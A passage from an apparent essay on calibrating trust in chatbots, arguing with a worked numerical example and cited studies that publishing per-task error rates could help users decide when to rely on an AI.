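Pessimism about chatbots is especially likely to become outdated, because someone who gives up on them after an error stops seeing their answers and has little chance to notice an improvement. Someone who trusts a chatbot too much keeps using it and may eventually discover that it is less accurate than they thought, though Jones and colleagues' results suggest that this can take a long time if nobody points out the errors.

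### What published error rates could do

Companies or independent testers could publish up-to-date error rates for each kind of task. Suppose a user has 50 questions of one kind, on which the AI is right 98% of the time, and 50 of another, on which it is right 62% of the time. Alone, the user is right on 75% of both. Someone who knows only the AI's average of 80% would accept everything and get 80 right. Someone who knows both rates would use the AI for the first kind and answer the second kind themselves:

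$$50 \times 0.98 + 50 \times 0.75 = 86.5$$

This user does better without spotting any errors. Vicente and Matute's participants could have gained in the same way from learning which samples the AI got wrong. That would have helped them far more than the 20% figure.

Published rates would not show whether a particular answer is wrong. They would also be misleading if the test questions were easier than the ones people ask, or if people used the system differently from the testers. In the trial of medical scenarios that Blanchard and colleagues describe, people using the models did far worse than the models did alone. A useful table would need to include results for ordinary users as well as for the AI alone.

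People would also have to believe the figures. Participants in Amaddio and colleagues' study may have doubted the accuracy figures they read, and people might doubt a company's figures for its own product more than a researcher's.
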